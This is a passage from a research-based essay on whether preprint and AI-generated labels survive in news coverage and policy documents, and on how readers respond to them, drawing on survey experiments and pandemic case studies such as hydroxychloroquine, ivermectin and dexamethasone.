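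A proper caveat also takes up space. Journalists told the researchers that their readers probably did not know what "preprint" or "peer review" meant, as Nieman Lab also reported. One said that writing "this is not peer reviewed" would require at least another sentence to explain why it mattered. In a short item, that sentence leaves less room for the finding. Many reporters seem to settle for using the term without explaining it, or linking to the paper without mentioning its status. Online, a link adds no words and looks like openness about sources, but the reader has to click on it, recognise a preprint server and notice the warning there. Of the German COVID-19 stories that cited a preprint, 97% gave enough detail for a reader to trace one, but only 45% called it a preprint.

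The headline is a further obstacle, because at most newspapers an editor writes it rather than the reporter. In April 2020 *The New York Times* ran a story that correctly told readers the research came from medRxiv, where articles have not yet been peer reviewed. But someone who saw only the headline, "Disposable N95 Masks Can Be Decontaminated, Researchers Confirm", would have thought the matter settled. Fleerackers and colleagues quoted the story as a good example of how to explain a preprint, and by their method it counts as a success.

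### Press releases

Some of the reporters interviewed had first heard of particular preprints through press releases, which they distrusted because of their promotional tone. Research on health news suggests that many exaggerations and missing caveats originate in press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. When a press release presented a correlation as cause and effect, 81% of the stories did the same, compared with 18% when the press release did not.

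In a follow-up, *Exaggerations and caveats in press releases and health-related science news* (2016), Sumner and colleagues pooled 996 press releases and 1,250 stories to study caveats. The odds that a story contained a caveat were more than nine times as high if the press release had one. Press releases with caveats received just as much coverage, so universities have little reason to fear losing coverage by including them.

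Adams and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, to account for the possibility that careful press officers simply attract careful reporters. Nine British press offices submitted 312 press releases before sending them out. For a random selection of these, the researchers suggested toning down the headline and main claims to match the evidence, adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. The press offices could refuse the changes.

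Many did refuse, which blurred the comparison. Among stories based on press releases that were supposed to get the added statement, 15% had such a caveat, against 10% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. When Adams and colleagues sorted the press releases by what they actually contained, the caveat appeared in 20% of stories based on releases that had it and almost none of the others. This second comparison is no longer randomized, but it suggests that reporters usually dropped the caveat when the press release had one and hardly ever added one themselves. As before, caution in the press release did not reduce coverage.

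In 2018 Britain's Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with scientists, introduced a labelling scheme for press releases, developed with the Academy of Medical Sciences. A short line at the top of the release states whether the work has been peer reviewed, what kind of evidence it provides, and whether the subjects were people, animals or cells. EurekAlert!, an American service that distributes press releases worldwide, displays similar information. A reporter on deadline can copy the status from the label, whereas a general warning leaves the reporter to work it out. Nobody appears to have run a trial to see whether reporters do copy it.

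### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues posted a preprint on arXiv called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

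The preprint became one of the most widely discussed papers of the year. On the project's website, the researchers gave a firm no to the question of whether such systems make people dumber. They asked journalists in particular to avoid words like "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", none of which appeared in the paper.

*Time* magazine reported that the study was small and had not been peer reviewed. It also explained that Kosmyna had not waited for review out of fear that policymakers would bring chatbots into kindergartens before the evidence was in. The story would have been classed as keeping the caveat in any of the counts described above. Yet its headline said that ChatGPT "may be eroding critical thinking skills", which the experiment had not measured. The researchers' list of words to avoid addressed this kind of exaggeration, which a notice about peer review does not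 prevent. But the list was a personal request from the researchers on a separate web page, so a reporter working from the PDF or another news story would not have seen it.

### Is half a good result?

About half of the stories kept some version of the preprint server's notice, though no law or contract obliges journalists to repeat it. That might count as a success, since other caveats appeared much less often. Simons and Schniedermann cite an analysis of 426 newspaper stories about initial biomedical findings, in which only 21% mentioned that other researchers needed to confirm the result. In the press release trial, about 20% of stories kept the statement about cause and effect. Reporters can repeat "not peer reviewed" without understanding a study's design, and the phrase means the same thing in every story, so a short, standard status label may be one of the easiest caveats to pass on.

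It is uncertain how much the notice contributed. The Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, has told reporters since 2019 to treat unreviewed research with "extreme care". In a survey of 633 science journalists that Fleerackers and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of those in North America and in Europe and Russia had adopted different procedures for preprints during the pandemic. Some of them would have mentioned a preprint's status even without a warning on the server. No study compares coverage of similar papers with and without a notice.

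General newspapers have more readers than medical sites and keep the caveat less often, so the share of readers who received a caveat may be lower than the 51% found by counting stories. In Zeng's data, 43% of stories in general news publications had some caveat, so the share would fall only to 43% even if every reader relied on such publications.

The content of the caveats is a bigger problem. Half of the stories had at least a word or phrase of caveat, but many had nothing more. By Zeng's figure, at most 15% told readers that nobody had reviewed the study. In the South African figures, 5% explained what follows from that. Experiments are needed to measure how much the word "preprint" alone helps readers, but the journalists who used it doubted that their readers understood it.

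Hilda Bastian, who writes the blog Absolutely Maybe, doubts that distinguishing preprints from journal articles is worth so much effort. Bastian no longer thinks publication status is a reliable guide to quality, because so many preprints are good and so many journal articles are poor. Bastian would prefer that journalists vet a preprint properly before they write about it. Vetting catches errors that a label cannot. But adding a label takes much less time and expertise, and the reporters who leave it out are probably often those least able to vet a paper, because they work to short deadlines or have no background in science.

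Medscape and *Wired* labeled preprints consistently, under the same news pressure as other outlets and with no more compulsion from the preprint servers. A voluntary notice can therefore work more than half the time, and the difference probably came from editors who made the caveat a routine part of the story. A label for AI-generated findings would depend on the same editors. It would also start at a disadvantage, because science reporters have had years to get used to "not peer reviewed", and nobody has yet settled on an equivalent for a result that a machine produced and no one has checked.

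## What readers do with a caveat they see

Some of the journalists who kept the caveat suspected that their readers would not know what it meant. Researchers have tested this by comparing people's reactions to the same story with and without a notice. The results mostly support the journalists' suspicion, although some wordings work better than others.

### The word "preprint"

*Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 415 American adults in April 2021, as COVID-19 vaccines were becoming widely available in the United States. Participants read a news story about a preprint suggesting that a vaccine protects people even if it gives them no side effects. Half read that the work was a preprint that outside experts had not yet evaluated, and the other half read only about "a study". The researchers also varied how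 firmly the story stated the findings. The hedged versions used "may" or "could" and included the scientists' admission that they didn't know why people react differently to the vaccine.

The preprint disclosure had no detectable effect on any of the seven outcomes, which included how certain the science seemed, how much readers trusted the scientists and whether they intended to get vaccinated. The effect sizes, measured as d (the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers), ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A sample of this size can miss a small effect, but the people who saw the disclosure rated the science as slightly less uncertain than the others did (3.22 against 3.28 on a seven-point scale). Hedging had small effects on all seven outcomes, with d between 0.21 and 0.29.

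When Ratcliff and colleagues asked participants what "preprint" meant, only 25% gave a fitting definition. About 10% said the work was unreviewed, not yet in a journal or publicly posted, and 15% said it was preliminary. Participants who had just read an explanation of the term did no better than the rest. In another study, described on Absolutely Maybe, some readers thought the word meant "complete and credible" information that would soon appear in a printed journal. The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints?* (2025) reports a study of over 1,700 American adults in which 30% showed some understanding of the term, but only 17% of non-students did.

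The disclosure may have been too easy to miss. In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller one, which added that no scientific journal had published the study. In late 2021, they showed 431 American adults and 837 students a story about mixing vaccine brands. Both groups noticed the disclosure. The students rated the science as less certain because of it (a d of about 0.3), but the general public did not. Among the public, those who noticed the disclosure most tended to see the science as more certain. This is only a correlation, but some readers may take openness about a study's status as a sign of quality. The disclosure did not change either group's trust in the scientists or the story, or their intention to get a booster shot.

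### "Not peer reviewed"

Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, asked people to rate the credibility of five findings from psychology and behavioural science on a seven-point scale. They told half the participants that the findings came from preprints and the other half that they came from peer-reviewed articles. Without further explanation, the preprint label made little difference. Among 204 people in Germany, the average rating was 4.09 in the preprint group and 4.24 in the peer-reviewed group. Among 466 people in the United States, the averages were 4.58 and 4.73. Both differences could be due to chance.

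A paragraph explaining how peer review works and why preprints lack it led 113 German students to rate preprints lower than peer-reviewed articles (3.67 versus 4.15, d = 0.70). Wingen and colleagues then cut the explanation to 44 words, short enough to print on a paper, and tested it on 727 Americans. The shorter version says that independent researchers usually evaluate the quality of scientific work and that this article has not yet gone through that standard procedure.

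| What participants read about the findings | Average credibility (1 to 7) | d, compared with peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed journal articles | 4.65 | |
| Preprints, not peer reviewed, with no explanation | 4.42 | 0.21 |
| The same, with an explanation from the preprints' authors | 4.39 | 0.25 |
| The same, with an explanation from no named source | 4.31 | 0.33 |

Wingen and colleagues had not expected the bare words "not peer reviewed" to work, but the second row shows that they did. The three preprint groups did not differ reliably in credibility. The explanation did lower readers' belief that the research had undergone strict quality control, so they understood the label better even though their overall verdict barely changed.

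There is only weak evidence that "not peer reviewed" works and "preprint" doesn't. The gap was 0.23 points with "not peer reviewed" and 0.15 with "preprint", in separate samples, and a difference that small between two experiments could easily be chance.

The adults in the study by Wicke and colleagues also learned that experts had not evaluated the work, yet they thought it no less certain. One likely reason is that Wingen and colleagues compared preprints with findings explicitly described as peer reviewed, while the newspaper readers in Wicke and colleagues' control group saw only "a study". Wingen and colleagues also made the notice harder to overlook. They asked participants how the findings had been published, made those who answered wrongly read the text again, and excluded anyone who failed twice. About 30% of the Americans they recruited to test the short explanation failed these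 checks, whereas ordinary newspaper readers who skim past a caveat are not screened out.

### "AI-generated"

Labels for AI use have a clearer but small effect on belief. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false headlines, some written by journalists and some by ChatGPT. An "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale in the first experiment and 0.12 in the second. Willingness to share them fell by 0.12 and 0.10 points, but these drops could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the label's overall effect was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label marking a headline as false.

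The second experiment also tested why the label had an effect. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant that AI had polished a journalist's article, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. With either definition, the label had no detectable effect. When participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the effect was about the same as with no definition. Readers apparently assume that nobody supervised the AI, and they react to that assumption more than to the use of AI. This matters for research because "AI-generated" covers both checked and unchecked work there.

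Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which makes their result more representative than most. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it.

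*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message arguing for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some nothing about the author. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet the label had no detectable effect on how much the message changed their views, how accurate they thought it was or how willing they were to share it.

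The estimated difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 either way. The label could therefore have reduced the message's effect by up to about a sixth, but not much more, without the experiment detecting it. The word "expert" may have offset some of the suspicion that "AI" arouses. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that logical, fact-based messages persuade people regardless of who wrote them. Similarly, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes studies in which an "AI-written" label made health messages less persuasive but strong arguments partly made up for it. The label may matter least on a well-argued scientific paper.

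Very few experiments have tested AI labels on writing about science. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with training in machine learning or a related subject to judge abstracts, the summaries that open research papers. Some abstracts were written by people, some were rewritten by a language model and some were written entirely by the model. Participants could not reliably tell which was which, but their beliefs about AI involvement changed their ratings of clarity and credibility. By contrast, *Man vs. machine*, an experiment in eleven countries with blog posts about research, found no distrust of AI-written text when readers knew whether a person or an AI had written it. In both studies AI supplied the wording, but no experiment seems to have tested how readers respond to a finding that an AI system produced and nobody has checked.

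### Belief, trust and action

A label can change what readers think of a claim without changing what they think of its source, or what they plan to do.

| Experiment and label | Belief in the claim | Trust | Support, sharing or intended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratcliff and colleagues, "preprint" with a brief explanation | No effect | No effect | No effect on vaccination plans |
| Wicke and colleagues, fuller disclosure, general public | No effect | No effect | No effect on booster plans |
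| Wicke and colleagues, fuller disclosure, students | Science seemed less certain | No effect | No effect on booster plans |
| Wingen and colleagues, "not peer reviewed" | Slightly lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Altay and Gilardi, "AI-generated" | Slightly lower | Trust in news unchanged | No clear effect on sharing |
| Wang and colleagues, "generated by ChatGPT" | Slightly lower | Not measured | Less interest in the policy, but no effect on support for it |
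| Gallegos and colleagues, "expert AI model" | No effect | Not measured | No effect on policy support or sharing |

Most of the effects were on belief, although the label tested by Wang and colleagues also made readers less interested in the policy. No label in these experiments clearly changed what people supported, shared or planned to do. That is discouraging for containment, because making readers a little more doubtful does no good if they use the finding anyway. But most people who read about a preprint have no decision to make, and those deciding about a vaccine had much more information than one news story.

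Labels for AI use can lower readers' opinion of the author more than their opinion of the claim. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* cites 13 experiments with over 3,000 participants in which people trusted others less for disclosing AI use. Akpinar and colleagues describe a study in which readers rated a text's quality just as highly but saw its creator as less qualified. In another study, cited in *Persuasion with Large Language Models (2024)*, people rated an adviser as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but they were just as willing to use or share its advice. This is a bad combination for a voluntary label, because honest authors lose standing while readers rely on the finding as much as before.

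### Findings without a label

Labels can also affect the items that don't carry them. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described an "implied truth effect": when only some false headlines have a warning, people find the unmarked false ones more believable and are more willing to share them. A reader may assume that someone checked everything and found nothing wrong with the unmarked items. A similar assumption about research would be dangerous, since many authors who use AI do not disclose it.

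Altay and Gilardi looked for this effect with AI labels and did not find it. In one version of their first experiment, only half of the AI-written headlines had a label, and people rated the unlabeled ones about the same as when there were no labels. In the second experiment, the presence of labels raised ratings of unlabeled headlines by 0.04 points on the six-point scale, which could be chance. The effect may be specific to warnings that something is false, because the absence of an "AI-generated" label doesn't show whether anybody checked the facts.

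Still, the experiment could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Its margin of error allows for a rise of 0.11 points, or about 2 on a 100-point scale. When few authors disclose AI use, a small rise in belief in unlabelled papers could outweigh a larger fall in belief in labelled ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 AI-generated papers carry a label, and that the label lowers belief in each by 3 points on that scale, or 300 in total. If belief in each of the other 900 rises by half a point, the total gain is 450, and the label has made readers more trusting overall.

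### Doubting sound findings

The opposite error is to reject a good finding because of its label. In experiments by Altay and Gilardi, the AI label lowered belief in true headlines about as much as in false ones, and it also lowered belief in headlines that journalists had written. Pennycook (2022) and co-authors found the same pattern in two experiments with 4,034 Americans. People who thought AI had written a headline rejected more false headlines but also more true ones, so the label did not make them better at telling the two apart.

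Whether such blanket scepticism helps depends on how many of the labelled findings are wrong. If most are, readers who doubt them all will usually be right. If only one in ten is wrong, as with a careful group of authors, those readers will doubt nine sound findings for each bad one. Wingen and colleagues defend some extra doubt about psychology preprints because findings in psychology often fail to replicate. They also argue that readers are entitled to know a paper's status and decide for themselves. Neither argument establishes how far credibility should fall, and none of these experiments compared readers' doubts with the error rate of the work they judged.

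Doubt can also spread to claims that the caveat doesn't cover. In the vaccine story used by Ratcliff and colleagues, the hedging concerned the link between side effects and protection, and every version quoted a researcher saying that people without side effects had no reason to worry. Readers of the hedged versions were still less inclined to get vaccinated, averaging 5.15 on a seven-point scale, against 5.60. The drop came mainly from people who dislike hearing about tentative science or who think of medical knowledge as fixed. Caution about the preprint could therefore lead a reader to skip the vaccine and face a greater risk from the virus.

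### Label fatigue

People who see a warning every day may stop noticing it, and this could plausibly happen with status labels. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Each participant in the experiments described here saw one article or at most 16 headlines. Ratcliff and colleagues leave open whether people gradually get used to uncertainty or eventually can't tolerate any more of it.

Two studies hint that readers may react less to caveats and labels as they get used to them. Six months after the first vaccine experiment, Wicke and colleagues found that hedging no longer reduced trust or willingness to get a shot. They suggest that the public may have grown more tolerant of uncertainty, but the later experiment also used milder hedging and a less contentious topic. Wang and colleagues found that the AI label reduced perceived accuracy less among people who had just read a short text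 about how widely AI now generates online content. If familiarity has this effect, the label should have less effect today than in 2024, when half of their participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

A label could also have less effect as it becomes common. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that earlier research found a trust penalty for AI-written text mainly where readers believed that only some of the material came from AI. If so, the penalty may shrink as AI becomes involved in most research.

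### What the label should say

The case for replacing the word "preprint" rests more on comprehension than on measured effects. Few people outside universities understand the word, and some misread it as a mark of quality. "Not peer reviewed" is about as short and harder to misread, and in one experiment it did almost as well as a full explanation. The explanation is still worth including where there is room, since it helped readers understand what was missing. Ratcliff and Fleerackers, in the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint?*, advise journalists to explain peer review briefly and warn that a preprint's findings may change.

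A caveat probably works better as part of the claim than as a description of the document. "The drug may reduce deaths" is hard to read without noticing the doubt, while "a preprint found that the drug reduces deaths" sounds certain to anyone who doesn't know what a preprint is. In both vaccine experiments, hedging made the science seem less certain to the general public, but the preprint disclosure did not in either. Hedging should express doubt only about what is uncertain, or it may put people off sound advice.

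The experiments suggest that a label on AI-generated findings should describe how they were checked. A label such as "An AI system produced this result, and no independent expert has checked it" would replace readers' guesses about human supervision with a fact. If an expert or a proof-checking program has verified the result, the label should say so, which might reduce undeserved suspicion of sound work. Once someone has shown that a finding is wrong, "false" or "withdrawn" would be a better label than "AI-generated", since "false" had more than three times the effect in the headline experiment. The proposed wording for AI findings is an inference from tests on headlines and preprints, and it needs its own trial.

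### From surveys to real use

These experiments probably exaggerate the effect a label would have in everyday life. Participants read the text for pay or course credit, often have to pass an attention test, and answer questions moments later. Outside a survey, readers see the caveat only if the story includes it, and only 15% of the pandemic stories that Zeng counted mentioned peer review. If "not peer reviewed" lowers credibility by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, as it did for attentive Americans, the average drop across the readers of all those stories would be about 0.03 points.

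People also can't reliably predict their own reactions. In the first headline experiment, about 60% of participants said that AI labels would make them doubt the headlines or avoid sharing them, but the measured effect was under three percentage points. Intentions are an imperfect guide to behaviour too. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with about 54,000 participants, which found that AI communicators changed people's intentions less than human ones did but changed their behaviour just as much. Those experiments compared communicators, not labels, but they are a reason to be careful with studies that measure only what people say they would do.

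Surveys could also understate the effect on some people. A patient deciding whether to take a drug has more reason to read the caveat than a volunteer rating five unfamiliar findings, and can ask a doctor what it means. Real papers also come with authors' names, institutions and other people's comments, which may reinforce a label or draw attention away from it. A preprint server could test the effect of labels by randomly assigning different notices to new papers and tracking how people share, cite and use them.

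## What governments and guideline writers did with preprint caveats

Health ministries, drug regulators and guideline panels, unlike most of the public, have to decide what to do about a finding, and their mistakes can affect millions of patients. They also employ specialists who can judge a study themselves, so in principle they need a label less than newspaper readers do.

### How often official documents cited preprints

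Before the pandemic, policy documents rarely cited preprints outside economics. *Who are COVID-19 guidelines & policy documents citing?* (2020), by Overton, a company that indexes policy documents, covered 4,372 documents from early 2020 that mentioned the coronavirus. Among all journals and preprint servers, medRxiv ranked fifth by number of papers cited in these documents, and SSRN, which hosts a lot of social science, ranked eighth.

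*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* examined 81 COVID-19 documents from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the British parliament's science office. Fifty-two of them cited preprints, 255 times in all, though preprints typically made up less than a fifth of their references. Thirty-eight documents on other subjects from the same bodies cited preprints only 16 times.

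Vignola-Gagné, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of the COVID-19 open sharing statement*, found that policy documents had cited only a minority of COVID-19 preprints: 15.1% of SSRN's, 11.8% of medRxiv's, 6.6% of bioRxiv's and 2.4% of arXiv's.

Officials seem to have chosen preprints fairly well. Preprints made up 275 of the 1,971 items in the first 100 editions of a research digest from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Publication and Impact of Preprints Included in the First 100 Editions*, Otridge, Ogden and colleagues (2022) found that about two-thirds of these preprints, excluding the most recent, had appeared in a journal by August 2021. Earlier studies had found a rate of 21% or less for COVID-19 preprints in general, but those preprints had often had less time to get through review.

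Some clinical guidelines relied heavily on preprints. *Methodology and experiences of rapid advice guideline development for children with COVID-19* describes a guideline that drew on them for six of its ten recommendations. Its developers acknowledged that the uneven quality of the evidence might make the guideline less reliable.

These counts miss any decision that left no written citation. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports that only about 7.7% of the documents in Overton's database cite scholarly work. The counts also miss spoken uses, such as a minister repeating a preprint's finding at a press conference.

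### Disclosure and updating

Nobody appears to have measured how often official documents identified the preprints they cited as preprints. The studies above counted references, and "medRxiv" in a reference list reveals a paper's status only to readers who know what medRxiv is. There is therefore no rate for official documents to compare with the retention rates for news stories.

Evans, Angelli-Nichols and colleagues provide the one good measurement of how often guidance was updated after cited preprints changed. Their paper, *Natural Language Processing to Assess the Role of Preprints in COVID-19 Policy*, covers 600 preprints cited in two US government series, the Department of Homeland Security's list of key questions about the virus and a weekly report on workplace safety. Journals published 486 of them during the study period. A program compared the preprint and journal abstracts sentence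 by sentence, and the researchers judged the differences it flagged. They found 105 papers with changes that could have altered guidance, for example about whether a treatment worked. In 44 cases, the change was relevant to what the guidance said. Only nine papers with policy-relevant changes led to an update.

The other 61 changes made no difference, mostly because the guidance was too general for the detail to matter or because officials had not relied on just one study. Cautious drafting therefore protected readers more often than updating did.

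No comparable count exists for withdrawn preprints. *Guidelines Are Urgently Needed for the Use of Preprints* (Ide, Koshiba and colleagues, 2021) cites a tally of eleven COVID-19 preprints withdrawn by 2 October 2020. Journal articles have the same problem. A later tally in *Publication rate and citation counts for preprints released during the COVID-19 pandemic* lists 13 retracted preprints and 20 retracted journal articles.

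An outdated claim can also spread from one official document to another. *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* (2020) found that COVID-19 policy documents with scientific references were cited by other policy documents more than twice as often as those without. An official who takes a finding from another agency's report may never see the preprint or its warning.

Officials may never receive a preprint's caveat, may leave it out when they pass the finding on, or may understand it and act anyway because of urgency or politics. A label that is harder to remove would help with the first two problems but do little about the third. Four episodes from the pandemic show how hard it can be to tell which problem occurred.

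### Hydroxychloroquine

On 20 March 2020 Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues in Marseille posted a small study of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on medRxiv. By the sixth day, 14 of 20 treated patients no longer tested positive for the virus, compared with 2 of 16 who had not received the drug. The researchers disclosed in the paper that they had not assigned patients at random and had left six treated patients out of the analysis, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. Counting those six as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 54%.

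medRxiv had put up its warning banner a few days earlier. But the *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents* published the same study online on 20 March, having accepted it a day after submission. An official who looked up its status would have found a peer-reviewed article.

President Donald Trump praised the drug on 19 March, after Raoult had publicised the results in a video. At a White House briefing the next day, Anthony Fauci called the evidence anecdotal. On 21 March, Trump tweeted that the drug, taken with an antibiotic, could be one of the biggest "game changers" in the history of medicine. On 28 March the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use for hospital patients who could not join a trial, judging that the drug might work and that its potential benefits outweighed its risks.

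The administration knew about the caveat, since Fauci delivered it at the president's briefing. Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that requested the authorisation, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pushed for much wider access to the drug. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, ten days after the researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. The journal retracted the Marseille paper in December 2024.

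### Ivermectin

In April 2020 a preprint on SSRN reported that 1.4% of 704 COVID-19 patients who received ivermectin, a drug for parasites, had died, compared with 8.5% of 704 similar patients who did not receive it. The data supposedly came from hospitals around the world through a company called Surgisphere. The study was observational, so even genuine data could have shown only an association.

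Peru added ivermectin to its treatment guidelines on 8 May. Carlos Chaccour, a researcher at the Barcelona Institute for Global Health, traced the decision partly to the preprint. Bolivia authorised the drug a few days later. Its health minister, Marcelo Navajas, said the drug had no scientific validation as a treatment for the virus, so the government knew of the caveat and went ahead anyway. The public record doesn't show whether Peruvian officials missed the preprint's status or discounted it.

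As a result, the claim became harder to check. Patricia García, a former Peruvian health minister who was running a trial of ivermectin in Lima, told *Nature* in October 2020 that about eight in ten would-be participants had already taken it.

Peer review did not stop officials from relying on Surgisphere's data either, and in this case the label "peer reviewed" gave them false reassurance. On 22 May *The Lancet* published a study that used the company's data and linked hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, and the WHO paused its own trial of the drug within days. The journal retracted the study on 4 June because nobody could verify the data. The ivermectin preprint also disappeared from SSRN.

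In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and colleagues posted a preprint of an ivermectin trial on Research Square, a server that labels its preprints as not peer reviewed by a journal. The drug appeared to reduce deaths by about 90%. Research Square withdrew the preprint in July 2021, after Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found copied text and patients recorded as having died before the study began. By then several meta-analyses had included the trial, which increased the drug's apparent benefit.

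The large guideline bodies were more careful. In January 2021 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines panel moved from advising against ivermectin to saying there was too little evidence to recommend for or against it. In March the WHO advised using it only in clinical trials. Both bodies appraised the trial evidence for themselves, so the notice on a preprint mattered less to them than it would to a minister.

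### The Santa Clara antibody survey

On 17 April 2020 Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford posted a preprint about a survey of 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive for antibodies to the coronavirus. After adjusting the sample to match the county's population, the researchers estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. That range meant 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, which implied that the virus killed a much smaller share of the people it infected than many had feared.

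medRxiv's banner marked the paper as unreviewed, but the abstract stated flatly that infection was far more widespread than the case count indicated. The most important caveat concerned the test. In the validation data, 2 of 401 samples without antibodies had tested positive. With so few samples, the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 1.7%, which is more than the 1.5% of residents who tested positive. False positives alone could therefore have produced the entire result. Critics pointed this out within days, many of them on the preprint's own page, where readers left 582 comments, the most for any COVID-19 preprint counted in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*. By the end of the month the researchers had posted a revision with a wider range, from 1.3% to 4.7%.

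Officials did little that would count as misuse. On 20 April, Los Angeles County's health department announced early results from a similar survey that used the same brand of test. The department's director, Barbara Ferrer, presented the undetected infections as a reason to keep up precautions. At the end of April, Santa Clara and neighbouring counties extended their stay-at-home orders through May. Even by the preprint's highest estimate, more than 95% of residents had no antibodies.

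The survey had more influence on the public argument over lockdowns. The label "not peer reviewed" was of limited use there, because readers couldn't learn from it that the problem was false positives. A warning that the test's error rate might account for every positive result would have been much more useful.

### Dexamethasone

On 16 June 2020 the RECOVERY researchers announced in a press release that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by a third among COVID-19 patients on ventilators and by a fifth among others receiving oxygen. The trial had randomly assigned 2,104 patients to the drug and 4,321 to usual care. The same day, Britain's chief medical officers told hospitals to start using it. The preprint, whose title ended in "Preliminary Report", went up on medRxiv on 22 June. The NIH panel recommended the drug on 25 June, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the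 results on 17 July.

British officials therefore acted a month before a journal published the study and six days before outsiders could read a paper. Some doctors objected, including the American surgeon Atul Gawande, who argued that after the recent retractions it was unacceptable to promote results by press release without the paper. Australia's guideline writers had a stricter rule. According to *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, they hastily drew up policies on when to consider preprints, and they let press releases inform a panel's discussion but not directly support a recommendation.

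Officials can weigh the harm from waiting against the chance of error. Suppose a treatment saves B lives per 1,000 patients if a finding is right and causes H deaths per 1,000 if it is wrong, and officials think the finding has probability p of being right. Acting now is better than waiting if pB > (1 − p)H, that is, if p > H/(B + H).

In the preprint, 29.0% of ventilated patients on dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 40.7% of those on usual care, so B is about 117. Harm was a real possibility, since the WHO had advised against routine steroids because of evidence from other viral infections. If H were 20, an invented figure, acting would be right whenever p exceeded 20/137, or about 15%. An official might reasonably lower their confidence in a large randomised trial from 95% to 90% because it had not been peer reviewed, but would have little reason to lower it to 15%.

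Peer review changed the results little. The reduction in deaths was 36% for ventilated patients and 18% for others on oxygen in the journal version, compared with 35% and 20% in the preprint. This seems typical of trials. Doron and Branch-Elliman (2023), in *Pandemic scientific data sharing recommendations*, conclude that clinical trial results change little after review, whereas modelling and observational studies often change substantially or never reach a journal.

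A label that made officials wait for peer review in every case would have led to more deaths here. The Marseille study of 36 patients and a randomised trial of more than 6,000 carried the same notice, although the trial deserved far more confidence. Officials could also use an unproven treatment while testing it, as RECOVERY did with both drugs.

The caveat that dexamethasone showed no sign of benefit in patients who did not need oxygen mattered more to patients than the one about peer review. In this group, 17.0% died on the drug and 13.2% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The NIH panel and the WHO both kept this caveat in their treatment advice, recommending against the drug for such patients.

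### Certainty grades in clinical guidelines

Guideline panels have their own status label. Under a system called GRADE, they rate the evidence for a recommendation as high, moderate, low or very low certainty, and separately decide whether the recommendation should be strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means nearly everyone in the situation should follow it. Low-certainty evidence should usually lead to a conditional one. The same people assign the grade and write the recommendation, so they can't overlook the grade.

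Guideline writers often make strong recommendations despite caveats about the evidence. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found that 96 of the 151 strong recommendations (63.6%) in a set of national guidelines were based on low-certainty evidence, very-low-certainty evidence or no studies.

| Certainty of the evidence | Strong recommendations | Conditional recommendations | Share that are strong |
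|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| Moderate | 31 | 11 | 74% |
| Low | 18 | 29 | 38% |
| Very low | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| No studies | 18 | 3 | 86% |

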